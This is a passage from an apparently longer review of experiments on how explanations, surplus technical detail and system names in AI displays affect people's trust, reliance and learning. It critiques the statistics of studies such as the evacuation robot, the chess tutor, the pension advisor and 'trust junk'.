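In 2020, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues adapted the wordings from the copying machine study for a robot in a simulated office building (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*). Online participants first followed the robot to a meeting room, and it led them on a pointless figure-eight detour around some cubicles. Then an alarm went off and a countdown began. A crowd of animated characters ran to the left while the robot pointed to an exit on the right.

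The robot asked participants whether they would like to follow it, with or without a reason. The researchers tracked where people went.

| Robot's message | Followed the robot | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No message (from an earlier experiment) | 7 of 59 | 12% |
| Request without a reason | 13 of 59 | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 | 32% |
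| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 | 44% |

Nayyar and colleagues conclude in their summary that even uninformative explanations make people more likely to follow the robot. They base this on the rise from 12% with no message to 25% with the placebic reason. But the robot in the 12% group had not asked anyone to follow it, and those participants came from a previous experiment, so the two groups were not formed by random assignment. The proper comparison is with the plain request, which gives a presence effect of 3 percentage points (95% interval from about −12 to 18). At the end of the paper, the researchers acknowledge that the effect of uninformative explanations was not significant.

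The content effect is larger. The share of people who followed the robot was 19 points higher when it claimed to know the closest exit than when it said "because I am a robot", with an interval from 2 to 36. This difference has p = .03 when people are classified only by whether they followed the robot. The researchers' own test, which also distinguished people who joined the crowd from people who did neither, did not find a significant difference, and the p = .03 result would not be significant after correcting for the number of messages they compared. Still, the estimates are close to those for large requests at the copying machine, where the presence effect was zero and the content effect 18 points. Both results fit the idea that people consider the reason when much depends on their decision.

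The successful reason was not strictly true, because both exits were the same distance away, but participants could not see this. Nearly half of them followed the robot once it claimed to know the way, even though they had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

In a second experiment with 116 people, the robot gave either the short reason about the closest exit or a long account of its training and its camera. The short explanation persuaded 42% and the long one 39%, and people who read the long one took about seven seconds longer to get out.

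In the first experiment, about 47% of participants reported that they had chosen to use the robot's guidance after the alarm, but only 31% went down the corridor to its exit. A questionnaire alone would have overstated the robot's influence by about half.

### Explanations that look wrong

People can also trust a system less because it gives explanations. The clearest example is an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which 60 students reviewed 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with the label a classifier had supposedly given it. For a third of the students, red boxes marked telling features such as eyes, ears and paws. For another third, the boxes marked background or nondescript patches of fur. The rest saw no boxes. The classifier labeled either 95% or 70% of the pictures correctly.

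The researchers drew the boxes by hand and had 14 people check them. They kept a picture only if at least 80% of the judgments matched the intended quality, so viewers could easily tell the sensible boxes from the others.

After the 40 pictures, the students predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new ones right, then estimated its accuracy as a percentage. In their predictions, students who had seen boxes on the background rated the classifier as less accurate than either of the other groups did, although it had performed equally well for all students at a given accuracy level. The type of explanation accounted for 29% of the variation in students' errors on this measure. For the percentage estimates, it accounted for 13%, and only the difference between the background-box and no-box groups was significant.

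Students did not think the classifier was more accurate when it showed sensible boxes than when it showed none. With about 20 students per type of explanation, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but there was no sign of the large effect that showing any explanation at all had in the diet app.

Neither a red box around a tree nor irrelevant neuroscience explains the conclusion, but they have opposite effects because viewers can see that the tree has nothing to do with the cat, whereas most readers cannot tell whether the frontal lobe has anything to do with the curse of knowledge. Neuroscientists can tell, and irrelevant neuroscience lowered their ratings of good explanations. Unlike the red box, a sentence that gives no information contains nothing that looks wrong.

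The students may still have been wrong to mark the classifier down. The new pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier's record on 40 pictures from that collection was better evidence than the boxes. A low estimate could be sensible for pictures from a different collection, because a classifier that really relied on a patch of grass might fail on cats photographed indoors.

### How easily people can check the output

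Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, suggest that experiments on explanations and trust disagree partly because some tasks are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a picture shows a cat, so people judge an image classifier by its answers and have little use for its explanations, except as a sign that something is wrong. When people cannot check the answer, the explanation is one of the few things they can use to judge the system. How easy an answer is to check is separate from how hard the task is to solve. A maze may be hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to verify, while a weak chess player cannot easily verify that a move is the best one.

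The researchers tested the hard-to-check case with 162 people, who thought they were helping to label data for an AI system. For each of eight items, participants made a prediction, saw the system's, and could then change their own. The system picked its answers at random and was wrong half the time. One group saw only these answers, and the other also saw explanations designed to make each answer look justified. People who read the explanations adopted the system's answer more often, felt more confident in their final choice and rated their trust in the system higher.

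The experiment shows that an explanation can raise trust in a system that performs no better than chance, but not that an uninformative explanation can, because the explanations argued for particular answers and there was no placebic group for comparison. In terms of the three-group design, it measured R − N with a misleading text in place of the real explanation.

The proposal explains the contrast between the diet app, where nobody could check which lunch was best, and the cat pictures. It fits the evacuation robot less well, because participants could not see either exit, yet the empty reason made little difference to them. However, they had seen the robot fail, and a poor record may matter more than a missing reason. Sadeghi and colleagues also already knew the results of earlier studies when they sorted them by how easily people could check the answers, which makes it easy to find a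 pattern. A stronger test would give the same placebic sentence to people doing easy and hard versions of one task.

Even a dependable rise in trust ratings would not show that the trust was deserved. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports two user studies of a predictive policing system that compared several types of explanation with none. In the first study, people who got a hybrid explanation reported more trust than those who got any other type. But in both studies, neither the type of explanation nor having one at all affected how well people's trust matched what the system deserved.

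## Experiments that measure learning and decisions as well as satisfaction

Trust ratings don't measure whether people learned anything from an explanation. Experimenters can test this by removing the explanations and seeing how well people do without them. Shymanski and colleagues have done this twice, with chess puzzles and with pension decisions, using the three-group design both times. They expected placebic explanations to satisfy people as much as actionable ones but teach them less.

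### The chess tutor

The first study taught two chess tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Online workers who knew the rules saw an example of each, then tried up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles. Every puzzle had one correct sequence of two moves.

When someone made a wrong move in practice, the tutor recommended the right one in a chat box. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also read a placebic sentence saying the move was the best, and a third also read an actionable sentence naming the tactic. Nobody got help in the test, where people earned a bonus for each puzzle they completed and lost a fifth of it for every mistake.

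The score for each attempt combines speed and accuracy:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

A perfect two-move solution in 30 seconds scores 0.129. The same solution in 48 seconds scores 0.102, as does a three-move solution in 32 seconds.

| Average score | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
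| Change | −7.3% | −21.3% | +2.2% |

During practice, the placebic group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = .024). In the test, the placebic group did worst, and significantly worse than the actionable group (p = .024). The actionable group also did better in the test than the group without explanations, but the difference was not significant.

Shymanski and colleagues suggest that an empty sentence improved practice scores by giving people confidence in the tutor and then in themselves. A simpler possible cause is the design of the screen. Whenever an explanation appeared, everything except the tutor's latest messages blurred for a moment, which drew people's attention to the chat box and so to the recommended move. Someone who copies the move finishes the practice puzzle sooner without learning the tactic.

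*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar but much larger gap between practice and test results in a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. Some students used a mathematics tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Their practice grades rose by 48%, but once they lost access they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version with safeguards for learning raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. Students had used the ordinary version as a crutch, so their practice grades were a poor measure of what they could do alone.

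The p-values make the chess results look more secure than they are. Before the analysis, the researchers discarded attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This cut the test data from 371 attempts by 97 people to 208 attempts by 70. The filter removed about 44% of the attempts in every group, which is reassuring, but the actionable group lost 12 of its 37 people and the placebic group lost 6 of its 31. Because the exclusions depended on how people did in the test, losing more weak players would inflate a group's results.

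The researchers also do not say whether their tests treated the 208 attempts as independent. If they did, the p-values are too small, because attempts by the same person tend to be similar, and even a small correction could make the .024 result non-significant. Workers' descriptions of their own chess skill did not correlate with their scores, so some must have misjudged their skill or answered carelessly.

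### Choosing a pension age

For the second study, Shymanski and colleagues recruited 189 people through Prolific, which vets research participants, and put 63 in each group. Participants chose the age, from 62 to 70, at which imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security. Waiting raises the monthly payment but leaves fewer years to collect it, so the best age depends heavily on how long the person will live. A table gave each person's lifespan, current age, marital status and basic benefit.

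After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best age to file and the size of their own error. The placebic group also read something like "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable group read that the person in the scenario had a long lifespan and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments. For some married couples, the actionable explanations added a less obvious rule, that benefits claimed on a spouse's record stop growing at 67. People in the other two groups could in principle have worked out these rules from the correct answers. The test had ten new scenarios with 18 choices, no explanations, and a bonus for accuracy.

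| Average error (years) | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |
| Change | −11.3% | −9.3% | −14.5% |

The actionable group made smaller errors than the placebic group (p = .0025), but its advantage over the group without explanations was not significant (p = .073). It earned significantly larger bonuses than both the placebic group (p = .0075) and the group without explanations (p = .036). The bonus fell by a quarter of its full value for each year of error, so a choice four or more years off earned none. The paper's abstract states that actionable explanations led to significantly better performance than either alternative, which is true of pay but not of average error. Both measures come from the same answers, and together they suggest that the actionable text probably helped a little. People who received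 it still missed the best age by an average of two and a half years on an eight-year scale.

The placebic text did not help. In equivalence tests, its readers matched the people who read nothing to within half a year on error (p = .036) and a tenth of the maximum on bonus pay (p = .001). But the half-year margin is generous. The actionable group's error was only 0.35 years lower than that of the group without explanations, so by the same standard the benefit of actionable explanations might also be too small to matter.

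Splitting the gain into a presence effect and a content effect gives an unusual result. Measured in years of error avoided,

0.35 = −0.18 + 0.53

The content effect is larger than the total gain because the placebic group did slightly worse than people who read no explanation. The same happened in the chess test, where the gain of 0.019 is the sum of a presence effect of −0.008 and a content effect of 0.027. In both studies, the placebic group's deficit accounts for about a third of the actionable group's lead over it. Neither deficit is statistically significant. If the deficits are real, they probably arose because reading an empty sentence takes time and attention, and people had only seven and a half minutes for the ten pension scenarios. Using a placebic baseline would then make real explanations look somewhat more useful than they are.

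Shymanski and colleagues also point out that the actionable group improved most between practice and test, but it improved by only 0.43 years, compared with 0.36 for the group without explanations and 0.31 for the placebic group. Most of its advantage was already there in the practice average. People may have picked up the rule about lifespan within the first few scenarios, or the group may have been better from the start. Errors on the first scenario, which everyone answered before reading any explanation, would help settle this, but the researchers do not report them.

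### What people said about the explanations

After the pension test, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, three for each of three measures. The table shows where the researchers found a difference between groups and where they could show equivalence.

| Measure | Groups compared | Significant difference | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | Placebic and actionable | No (p = .843) | Shown, narrowly (p = .048) |
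| Satisfaction with the practice section | Placebic and actionable | No (p = .451) | Not shown (p = .253) |
| Explanatory power | Placebic and actionable | No (p = .091) | Not shown (p = .416) |
| Test error | None and placebic | No (p = .467) | Shown (p = .036) |
| Bonus pay | None and placebic | No (p = .845) | Shown (p = .001) |

Only one of the three ratings therefore supports the claim that people found empty and useful explanations equally satisfying. Two of that rating's three statements were about enjoyment ("I enjoyed the AI agent" and one about finding the collaboration enjoyable), and people can enjoy an agent equally whether or not it teaches them anything. The questions about explanatory power measured more closely whether the explanations had worked. The actionable group gave higher ratings on those questions, but the difference was not significant.

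The chess study is weaker evidence that placebic and actionable explanations satisfy people equally. Shymanski and colleagues count the study as support for that hypothesis because none of its ratings differed significantly between groups (p = .504 for satisfaction with practice, .851 for satisfaction with the agent and .213 for explanatory power). But they ran no equivalence test, and with about 32 people per group and a typical spread of answers, they could easily have missed a difference of half a point on the 7-point scale.

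In both studies the researchers also expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but they did not in either. In the pension study, the researchers could compare the two groups only on satisfaction with the practice section, where the difference was not significant (p = .607). In the chess study, people who got no explanations gave, if anything, the highest satisfaction ratings. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the blurred screen annoyed the others. For the pension study, they suggest that the explanations made little difference because participants liked enough other things about the design.

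These results are hard to reconcile with those from the diet app, where empty explanations seemed to raise trust a good deal. The whole reason may be that satisfaction and trust are different things. But the pension participants also saw the correct answer and their own error after every scenario, while people using the diet app never learned whether its advice was good. People who can see the right answer may not care much whether an explanation comes with it.

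#### How learning gets lost in a rating

In the pension study, satisfaction depended more on how well people had done than on which explanations they had read. People with larger test errors were less satisfied with the practice section (r = −0.39) and gave the explanations less credit (r = −0.32). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). Participants saw their error and pay after every choice in the test and filled in the questionnaire afterwards. Those who had earned very little therefore had good reason to disagree that the practice section had prepared them well.

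This link matters, but it is too weak to make satisfaction a good substitute for a test. The published averages and test statistics imply that the actionable group's test error was about 0.6 standard deviations lower than the placebic group's. If explanations affect satisfaction with practice only by changing how well people do, then with a correlation of 0.39 the two groups should differ in satisfaction by 0.6 × 0.39, or about 0.23 standard deviations, which matches the observed difference of 0.23. An experiment with 63 people per group would detect a difference of that size only about one time in four.

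So participants may well have rated the better explanations higher, but by too small a margin for a study of this size to detect. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that ratings need to be backed up with objective measures. The calculation supports that conclusion, but gives less support to the stronger claim that people cannot tell a useful explanation from an empty one.

### Invented reasons for Eurovision predictions

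As with learning, whether people follow advice can differ from what they report. In the 2023 experiment that introduced the term "bogus explanations", Spillner and colleagues asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last in its year. Participants read the lyrics and heard 20 seconds of the music before guessing. They then saw the predictions of an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers. The AI did not exist, and the researchers fixed its predictions so that exactly half were right.

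Half of the participants also read explanations of the predictions, which were plausible but unfaithful rather than placebic. The researchers picked a random line from each song, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it for an explanation. For an Austrian song called "Einfach Weg", ChatGPT wrote that a line about having thought it was too late suggested determination and perseverance. It also praised the singer's "emotive delivery" and the upbeat tempo, although the AI making the predictions had supposedly been given only the artist, the country and the lyrics.

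| | No reasons | Invented reasons |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 40 | 40 |
| Correct before seeing the AI's predictions | 63% | 70% |
| Average rate of switching to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 8% | 8% |
| People who switched at least once | 10 | 7 |
| People who answered the trust questionnaire | 16 | 15 |
| Median trust (−2 to +2) | −0.55 | −0.22 |

Spillner and colleagues conclude that people given reasons followed the AI less but reported trusting it more. The claim that they followed it less rests on a difference of three people, 10 against 7, which chance would often produce (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p of about .59). The average switching rate was the same in both groups. The group with reasons had also happened to do better before seeing any predictions, and three of its members recognised several of the songs, so they had less cause to change their minds. The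 researchers report no statistical differences in switching or in perceptions of the AI.

The second half is based on the 31 people who completed the trust questionnaire. Both medians are negative, so people given reasons distrusted the AI slightly less. But they were more pessimistic about whether it could predict the next Eurovision winner, which suggests more distrust.

The missing questionnaires are a bigger problem than the small numbers. In the group without reasons, only one of the 16 people who answered the trust questions had ever followed the AI, compared with nine of the 24 who didn't answer. The group's trust scores therefore come almost entirely from people who never followed the AI, which alone could have lowered the median. The apparent conflict between trust and behavior comes partly from comparing different people.

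Of the 23 people who wrote comments about the reasons, ten found them at least somewhat plausible and two found them implausible. Five more thought them plausible but doubted that the AI had enough information to be accurate, and one noticed that different reasons contradicted each other. Nobody mentioned that the AI could not have heard the singer's delivery. Yet many of those who found the reasons plausible kept their own answers, perhaps because they preferred to rely on what they heard in the song.

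### The follow-up on trust and reliance

The same group tested whether the mismatch would appear again in a larger study, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026). They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants saw the grades, family background and tuition payments of 15 real students and predicted who would graduate and who would drop out. A simulated AI gave its own prediction for each student and got 11 of the 15 right. Participants did not learn whether their decisions had been correct until the end.

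For half of the participants, the table highlighted the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction. Separately, the researchers required about half of the participants to decide for themselves before seeing the prediction, as in the Eurovision experiment, and showed it to the others immediately.

Reported trust and reliance were only weakly related. The correlation between trust and the rate of agreeing with the AI was 0.25 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35). Among people who decided first, trust had the same correlation with how often they switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in reported trust account for about 6% of the variation in agreement, which is far too little for one measure to replace the other. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a paradox, since people who trusted the AI more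 did follow it slightly more.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers count agreement. A person who reaches the same answer independently counts as agreeing with the AI, even if they don't trust it at all. Switching to the AI's answer is a better measure of its influence, because it includes only cases where the person first disagreed. But researchers can observe switching only if they make people decide before seeing the AI's answer, and deciding first may change what people do.

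In this study it apparently did. The effect of explanations on reported trust depended on when people saw the prediction.

| Average trust (1 to 5) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decided first | 3.20 | 3.34 |
| Saw the AI's prediction at once | 3.25 | 3.09 |

The effect of explanations on trust differed between the two procedures (p < .01), although neither effect is reliable by itself, since each is only about one and a half standard errors. This fits the Eurovision result, where everyone decided first and the group given reasons also reported higher trust. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already formed a view found the AI more trustworthy when its explanation confirmed their reasoning. Researchers who used only one of the two procedures could therefore have reported that explanations raise trust, or that they lower it slightly.

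Explanations had no significant effect on agreement or overreliance. Deciding first increased the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by nearly 60%, although earlier work had suggested it would reduce overreliance. Some researchers recommend this procedure because it should make people think before they accept advice. The experiment included only four wrong predictions, so the figure could depend on the particular students, who faced no penalty for being wrong. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who have thought about a case will defend their answer.

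The study had no group that saw placebic explanations, so its data cannot show how much of the small rise in trust among people who decided first came from the presence of an explanation and how much came from its content.

### Why ratings and behavior come apart

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people did better with the explanations they trusted less. Participants judged whether the food on a plate contained more than a certain percentage of fat, with advice from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. The AI explained its advice by listing the main ingredients it had recognised for half of the plates, and by showing four photographs of plates it had identified as similar for the other half.

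The 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 on a 5-point scale, against 3.44 with photographs). When the AI's advice was right, they did about equally well with either kind of explanation. When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with ingredients. In one example, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Such a mistake is easy to see when four pictures of fries appear beside a plate of churros.

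People trusted the ingredient lists more and followed them more, so they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Trust therefore conflicted with performance, not with reliance. The same will happen in any experiment where the AI is sometimes wrong and a display increases trust without helping people spot errors.

Buçinca and colleagues think that effort explains the preference. Working out fat content from a list of ingredients takes thought, so people may have skipped it and accepted the advice. They may also have taken the harder explanation as a sign of a more competent AI. A second task supports the idea that attention matters. The researchers told 183 other people the true fat content and asked them to predict what the AI would decide, which forced them to study the explanations. These people trusted the AI more when it showed photographs (3.55, against 3.40 with ingredients), the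 reverse of the first result, although the explanations were nearly the same. Researchers would have recommended the photographs if they had used only the second task, and the lists if they had used only trust ratings from the first.

People can also rely on a system they do not particularly trust, if it gives them information they can act on. *Missing Pieces* (2024) reports a field study of gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. One of the displays that showed a range of possible earnings got the lowest trust ratings of the four versions tested, 2.77 compared with 3.16 for the basic display. Yet reliance was much higher on this display than on the basic one, 0.59 compared with 0.32. A range shows that the estimate may be wrong, which could lower trust, but a driver can plan around it.

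Even two ratings of the same system can move in opposite directions. In an experiment reported in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people found a system more predictable but trusted it less when it highlighted the influential parts of an input than when it showed bar charts. This is reasonable if the highlights show how the system will go wrong. Combining the two ratings into one "user perception" score would have hidden both effects.

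People may also not notice that they are learning. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* compared two ways of teaching the same university physics material. Students in classes with active exercises learned more than students who listened to polished lectures, but felt that they had learned less. Similarly, learners could feel that they learned less from an explanation that makes them work something out than from a smooth sentence with no content, which gives them nothing to struggle with.

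The feeling of learning is not always wrong. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a similar comparison with medical students, who felt that they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people who already have a degree and a year of medical training may be better at judging their own learning. Expertise might also help people judge explanations from AI systems. Shymanski and colleagues think their chess players did not rate actionable explanations more highly because they lacked expertise, and almost nobody in the pension study claimed to be an expert on Social Security. A chess coach or a pension adviser might have given the empty sentences much lower ratings.

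## Experiments on surplus technical detail in AI displays

People learned too little from the empty sentences in the chess and pension experiments. An AI display can also give people plenty of accurate information that doesn't help them judge the system. Accuracy figures, charts and facts about the training data make a model look transparent, whether or not they include what users need to know.

### The idea of trust junk

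In 2022, researchers met for a week at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to discuss how charts affect people's trust in machine learning. The seminar's report, *Interactive Visualization for Fostering Trust in ML* (Chau, Endert and colleagues), lists a working group called "Trust Junk and Evil Knobs". The group's nine members and three others published a paper on the subject in 2024.

In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues define trust junk as a visualization that designers use to raise trust although it has "no meaningful connection with the underlying model or data". They modelled the term on "chart junk", the decoration that clutters a graph. Examples of trust junk include the logo of a respected organisation and a "placebo button", like those at some pedestrian crossings, which gives people a feeling of control but does nothing. The "knobs" are design choices,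 such as how many views of the data to offer, that designers can turn up far enough to overwhelm or mislead people.

Wall and colleagues drew on a review of 65 papers and ran no experiment, so their paper offers hypotheses about trust junk but no evidence that it works. They also cite the diet-app experiment as showing that uninformative explanations improve trust just as much as informative ones, but that experiment had ten people per group, which is too few to establish that the effects are equal.

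### A model that fails every Black man

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested the idea with a deliberately unfair model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, which Americans take to become lawyers. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass, regardless of grades, test scores or anything else about the candidate.

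The researchers built the model on records of 20,000 people who took the exam between 1991 and 1997. It is right about 93.7% of them, which sounds impressive, but 94.8% of the candidates passed. Someone who predicted a pass for everyone, without looking at any data, would therefore do better. The two rules differ only in what they predict for Black men. With both groups measured as a share of all candidates,

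93.7% = 94.8% + (Black men who failed) − (Black men who passed)

Black men who passed must therefore outnumber those who failed by 1.1% of all candidates, or about 220 people. Using race and gender makes the model both unfair and less accurate.

Participants saw eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three displays:

- The sparsest display (28 people) gave the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model.
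- The middle display (27 people) added accuracy figures.
- The fullest display (28 people) also had charts comparing the candidate's scores with everyone else's, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

All of this information was correct, and much of it came from the model's training data, so it does not quite fit the 2024 definition of trust junk. Correll and colleagues still count it as junk because it doesn't help anyone find out whether the model is fair. This broader meaning is more useful because surplus detail can be true and still mislead.

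The p-values in the table test for any difference among the three groups.

| Measure | Fullest display | Other displays | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% (both together) | .0025 |
| Overreliance, as a percentage "of errors" | 89.3% | 75.3% (both together) | .008 |
| Trust score | 25.3 | 20.1 (middle), 16.8 (sparsest) | .012 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 (both together) | .001 |
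| Agreement that the model is fair across races (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.8 (middle), 3.9 (sparsest) | .035 |

People with the fullest display agreed with the model on about one more candidate in eight. If the other two groups had similar rates, the reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 20 percentage points for the difference. The gap in trust between the fullest and sparsest displays was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. The middle group's trust did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

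The overreliance figures are harder to interpret. They could mean that people followed 89.3% of the model's wrong outputs, or that 89.3% of people's mistakes came from following the model. The second reading fits the overall averages better. Participants agreed with the model 73.9% of the time and were right 66.6% of the time. If they had followed about 80% of its wrong outputs, these averages would imply that the model was wrong about only one of the eight candidates, and with one wrong output per person, a gap of this size would probably not have been significant in such small groups. On the second reading, the percentage can rise simply because people agree more often when the model is right, so a higher percentage is weak evidence that they accepted more wrong outputs.

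#### Ratings of fairness

The paper's conclusions about fairness are stronger than its data support. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of gender bias (p = .48), bias in general (p = .16) or ethics (p = .13). They differed significantly only on the question about race, and that difference would not remain significant after correcting for the four questions asked. The averages for the other questions differed in the same direction, so a larger study might find an effect.

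The participants' written answers are more worrying. Twelve of the 28 people with the sparsest display mentioned a possible problem with race or gender. People in the other two groups were less likely to mention one, and less likely to say that important information was missing. One participant wrote that the model was fair because "it has no racial or gender bias". Nobody worked out how the model made its predictions, and only three people came close, for example by naming race and family income.

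This suggests that surplus detail can distract people from a problem even if it doesn't impress them. Race and gender made up a larger part of the sparsest display. The fuller displays gave people more to look at, and charts of every score implied that the model used all the scores.

#### Whether irrelevance caused the effect

The experiment cannot show that irrelevant detail raises trust, because Correll and colleagues chose some of the details to mislead viewers. For example, the profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results but not the model's predictions. If the profiles had included the predictions, viewers might have noticed that the model predicted failure for Black men who had passed. People with the fullest display therefore saw both more detail and more misleading detail.

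Some of the detail was also relevant to the task. Participants had to judge whether a candidate would pass, and the results of similar candidates are a sensible guide to that. Nearly everyone in the records had passed, so these results would usually have suggested a pass, which the model also predicted for everyone except Black men. Participants could therefore have agreed with the model more often without relying on it. This would not directly explain the higher trust scores, though people may trust a model more when its predictions match what they already think.

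The accuracy figure is also relevant, but leaving out the pass rate made it misleading. People who read that a model is right 93.7% of the time have some reason to trust it, unless they also know that 94.8% of candidates passed.

No group saw information that would have exposed the unfairness, such as the model's predictions by race or the weight it gave to each fact. The study therefore varied only the amount of unhelpful detail. To isolate the effect of irrelevance, researchers would need two displays of equal length, one with this fairness information and one with facts that clearly have no bearing on the prediction, such as the programming language. If the display of irrelevant facts produced more trust than the sparsest display, irrelevant detail would be the likely cause.

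The experiment also does not test the effect of the university's name, because all three groups saw it. It does show that a display containing only true statements can make people trust a bad model more.

### Numbers that nobody explained

Raw numbers from inside a model are a purer kind of technical detail, because most viewers cannot use them at all. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of three robots fetching food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots differed only in the text beside them. One gave reasons, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its action ("I will stand still"), which is close to a placebic explanation, because viewers could already see what it was doing. The third displayed five long, unlabeled decimals, one for each possible action.

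These decimals were Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The robot takes the action with the highest value. Someone who knew this could tell which action the robot would take, but not why.

Ninety-six students on a university AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming ranked the robots from first to third on five qualities. The students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent (p = .011) but less understandable (p = .002) than the one that announced its actions. They had about equal confidence in the two (p = .87). The online workers had more confidence in the robot that announced its actions (p = .014) and found no robot more intelligent than another.

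Some people took their own confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence. One online worker wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." The students more often thought the numbers must come from a formula and would help an engineer find faults. One student didn't understand the robot's method but still preferred that robot because it was visibly calculating something.

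Technical training therefore seems to have made people more impressed by unexplained numbers. Across all five qualities, the students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice those of the online workers. In the nonsense mathematics experiment, by contrast, people with scientific or technical degrees were not swayed by an irrelevant equation. Both results could depend on whether people assume the detail is relevant. A scientist can tell that an equation has nothing to do with an abstract about anthropology, but an AI student knows that numbers like these often matter and can easily imagine how.

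Ehsan and colleagues call this faith in numbers unwarranted, which is only partly fair. A few students worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and some guessed that the numbers measured reward. Labeled Q-values would help engineers locate a fault, so the students were right that the numbers could be useful in principle. But they were wrong to give the robot credit for information they could not yet use.

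The robot with numbers still came last overall, and the robot that gave reasons came first by a wide margin. Unexplained numbers made a robot seem cleverer to some people, but did not make up for the lack of a reason. The experiment also cannot show how large the differences were, since people had to rank the robots even if they saw little difference between them.

### What the system is called

The smallest technical detail in a display is the name of the system. Correll and colleagues called their model an "AI system" partly to make it seem more complex and accurate than it was. They based this choice on *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022), which reports two experiments. Its lead author, Markus Langer, is not the Langer of the copying machine study.

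In the first experiment, 397 people each rated one of ten terms without being told what the system was for. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than "automated system", "decision support system" or "computer", and as more capable than "algorithm", "machine learning" or "sophisticated statistical model". But the term made no significant difference when people compared the system with a human on thirteen tasks, such as reading X-rays or predicting the weather.

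In the second experiment, 622 people read about a manager or a system that either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated call-centre staff from recordings, then rated their trust on a 7-point scale. They trusted the system less when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model". A name that makes a system sound powerful can evidently also make people less willing to trust it with decisions about someone's work.

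Markus Langer and colleagues describe this as an overall difference, but their regression compares the terms only for evaluating staff, its reference task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favorable ratings of any term for that task but the least favorable for assigning factory work. The choice of term also had no significant effect on how just people rated the procedure on a seven-question scale. The effect of a technical name therefore seems to depend on both the task and the question asked.

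*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) found that a system's name also affected what people did. The researchers gave 568 people advice on predicting stock prices or measuring romantic attraction, and tracked how far they moved their own estimates towards it. In both tasks, people followed the advice more when it came from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot". But the two words suggest different products, so people may have been responding to what they knew about chatbots rather than to how technical the word sounds.

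### When more explanation lowers trust or agreement

In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec tested how much to tell students about an algorithm that adjusted their essay grades. Students in a real online course marked each other's work, and the algorithm corrected each grade for markers who were harsh, lenient or unreliable. The analysis covers 103 students, each of whom Kizilcec randomly assigned to one of three versions of the page that announced their grade.

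The first version gave only the grade. The second added an explanation that the grade had been adjusted for bias and accuracy, using "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". The third also showed the original marks and how the algorithm had changed them. Students then answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted students as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than two points above the grade they received.

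| Information given | Disappointed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only (39 people) | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure (34) | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original marks (30) | 2.77 | 3.89 |

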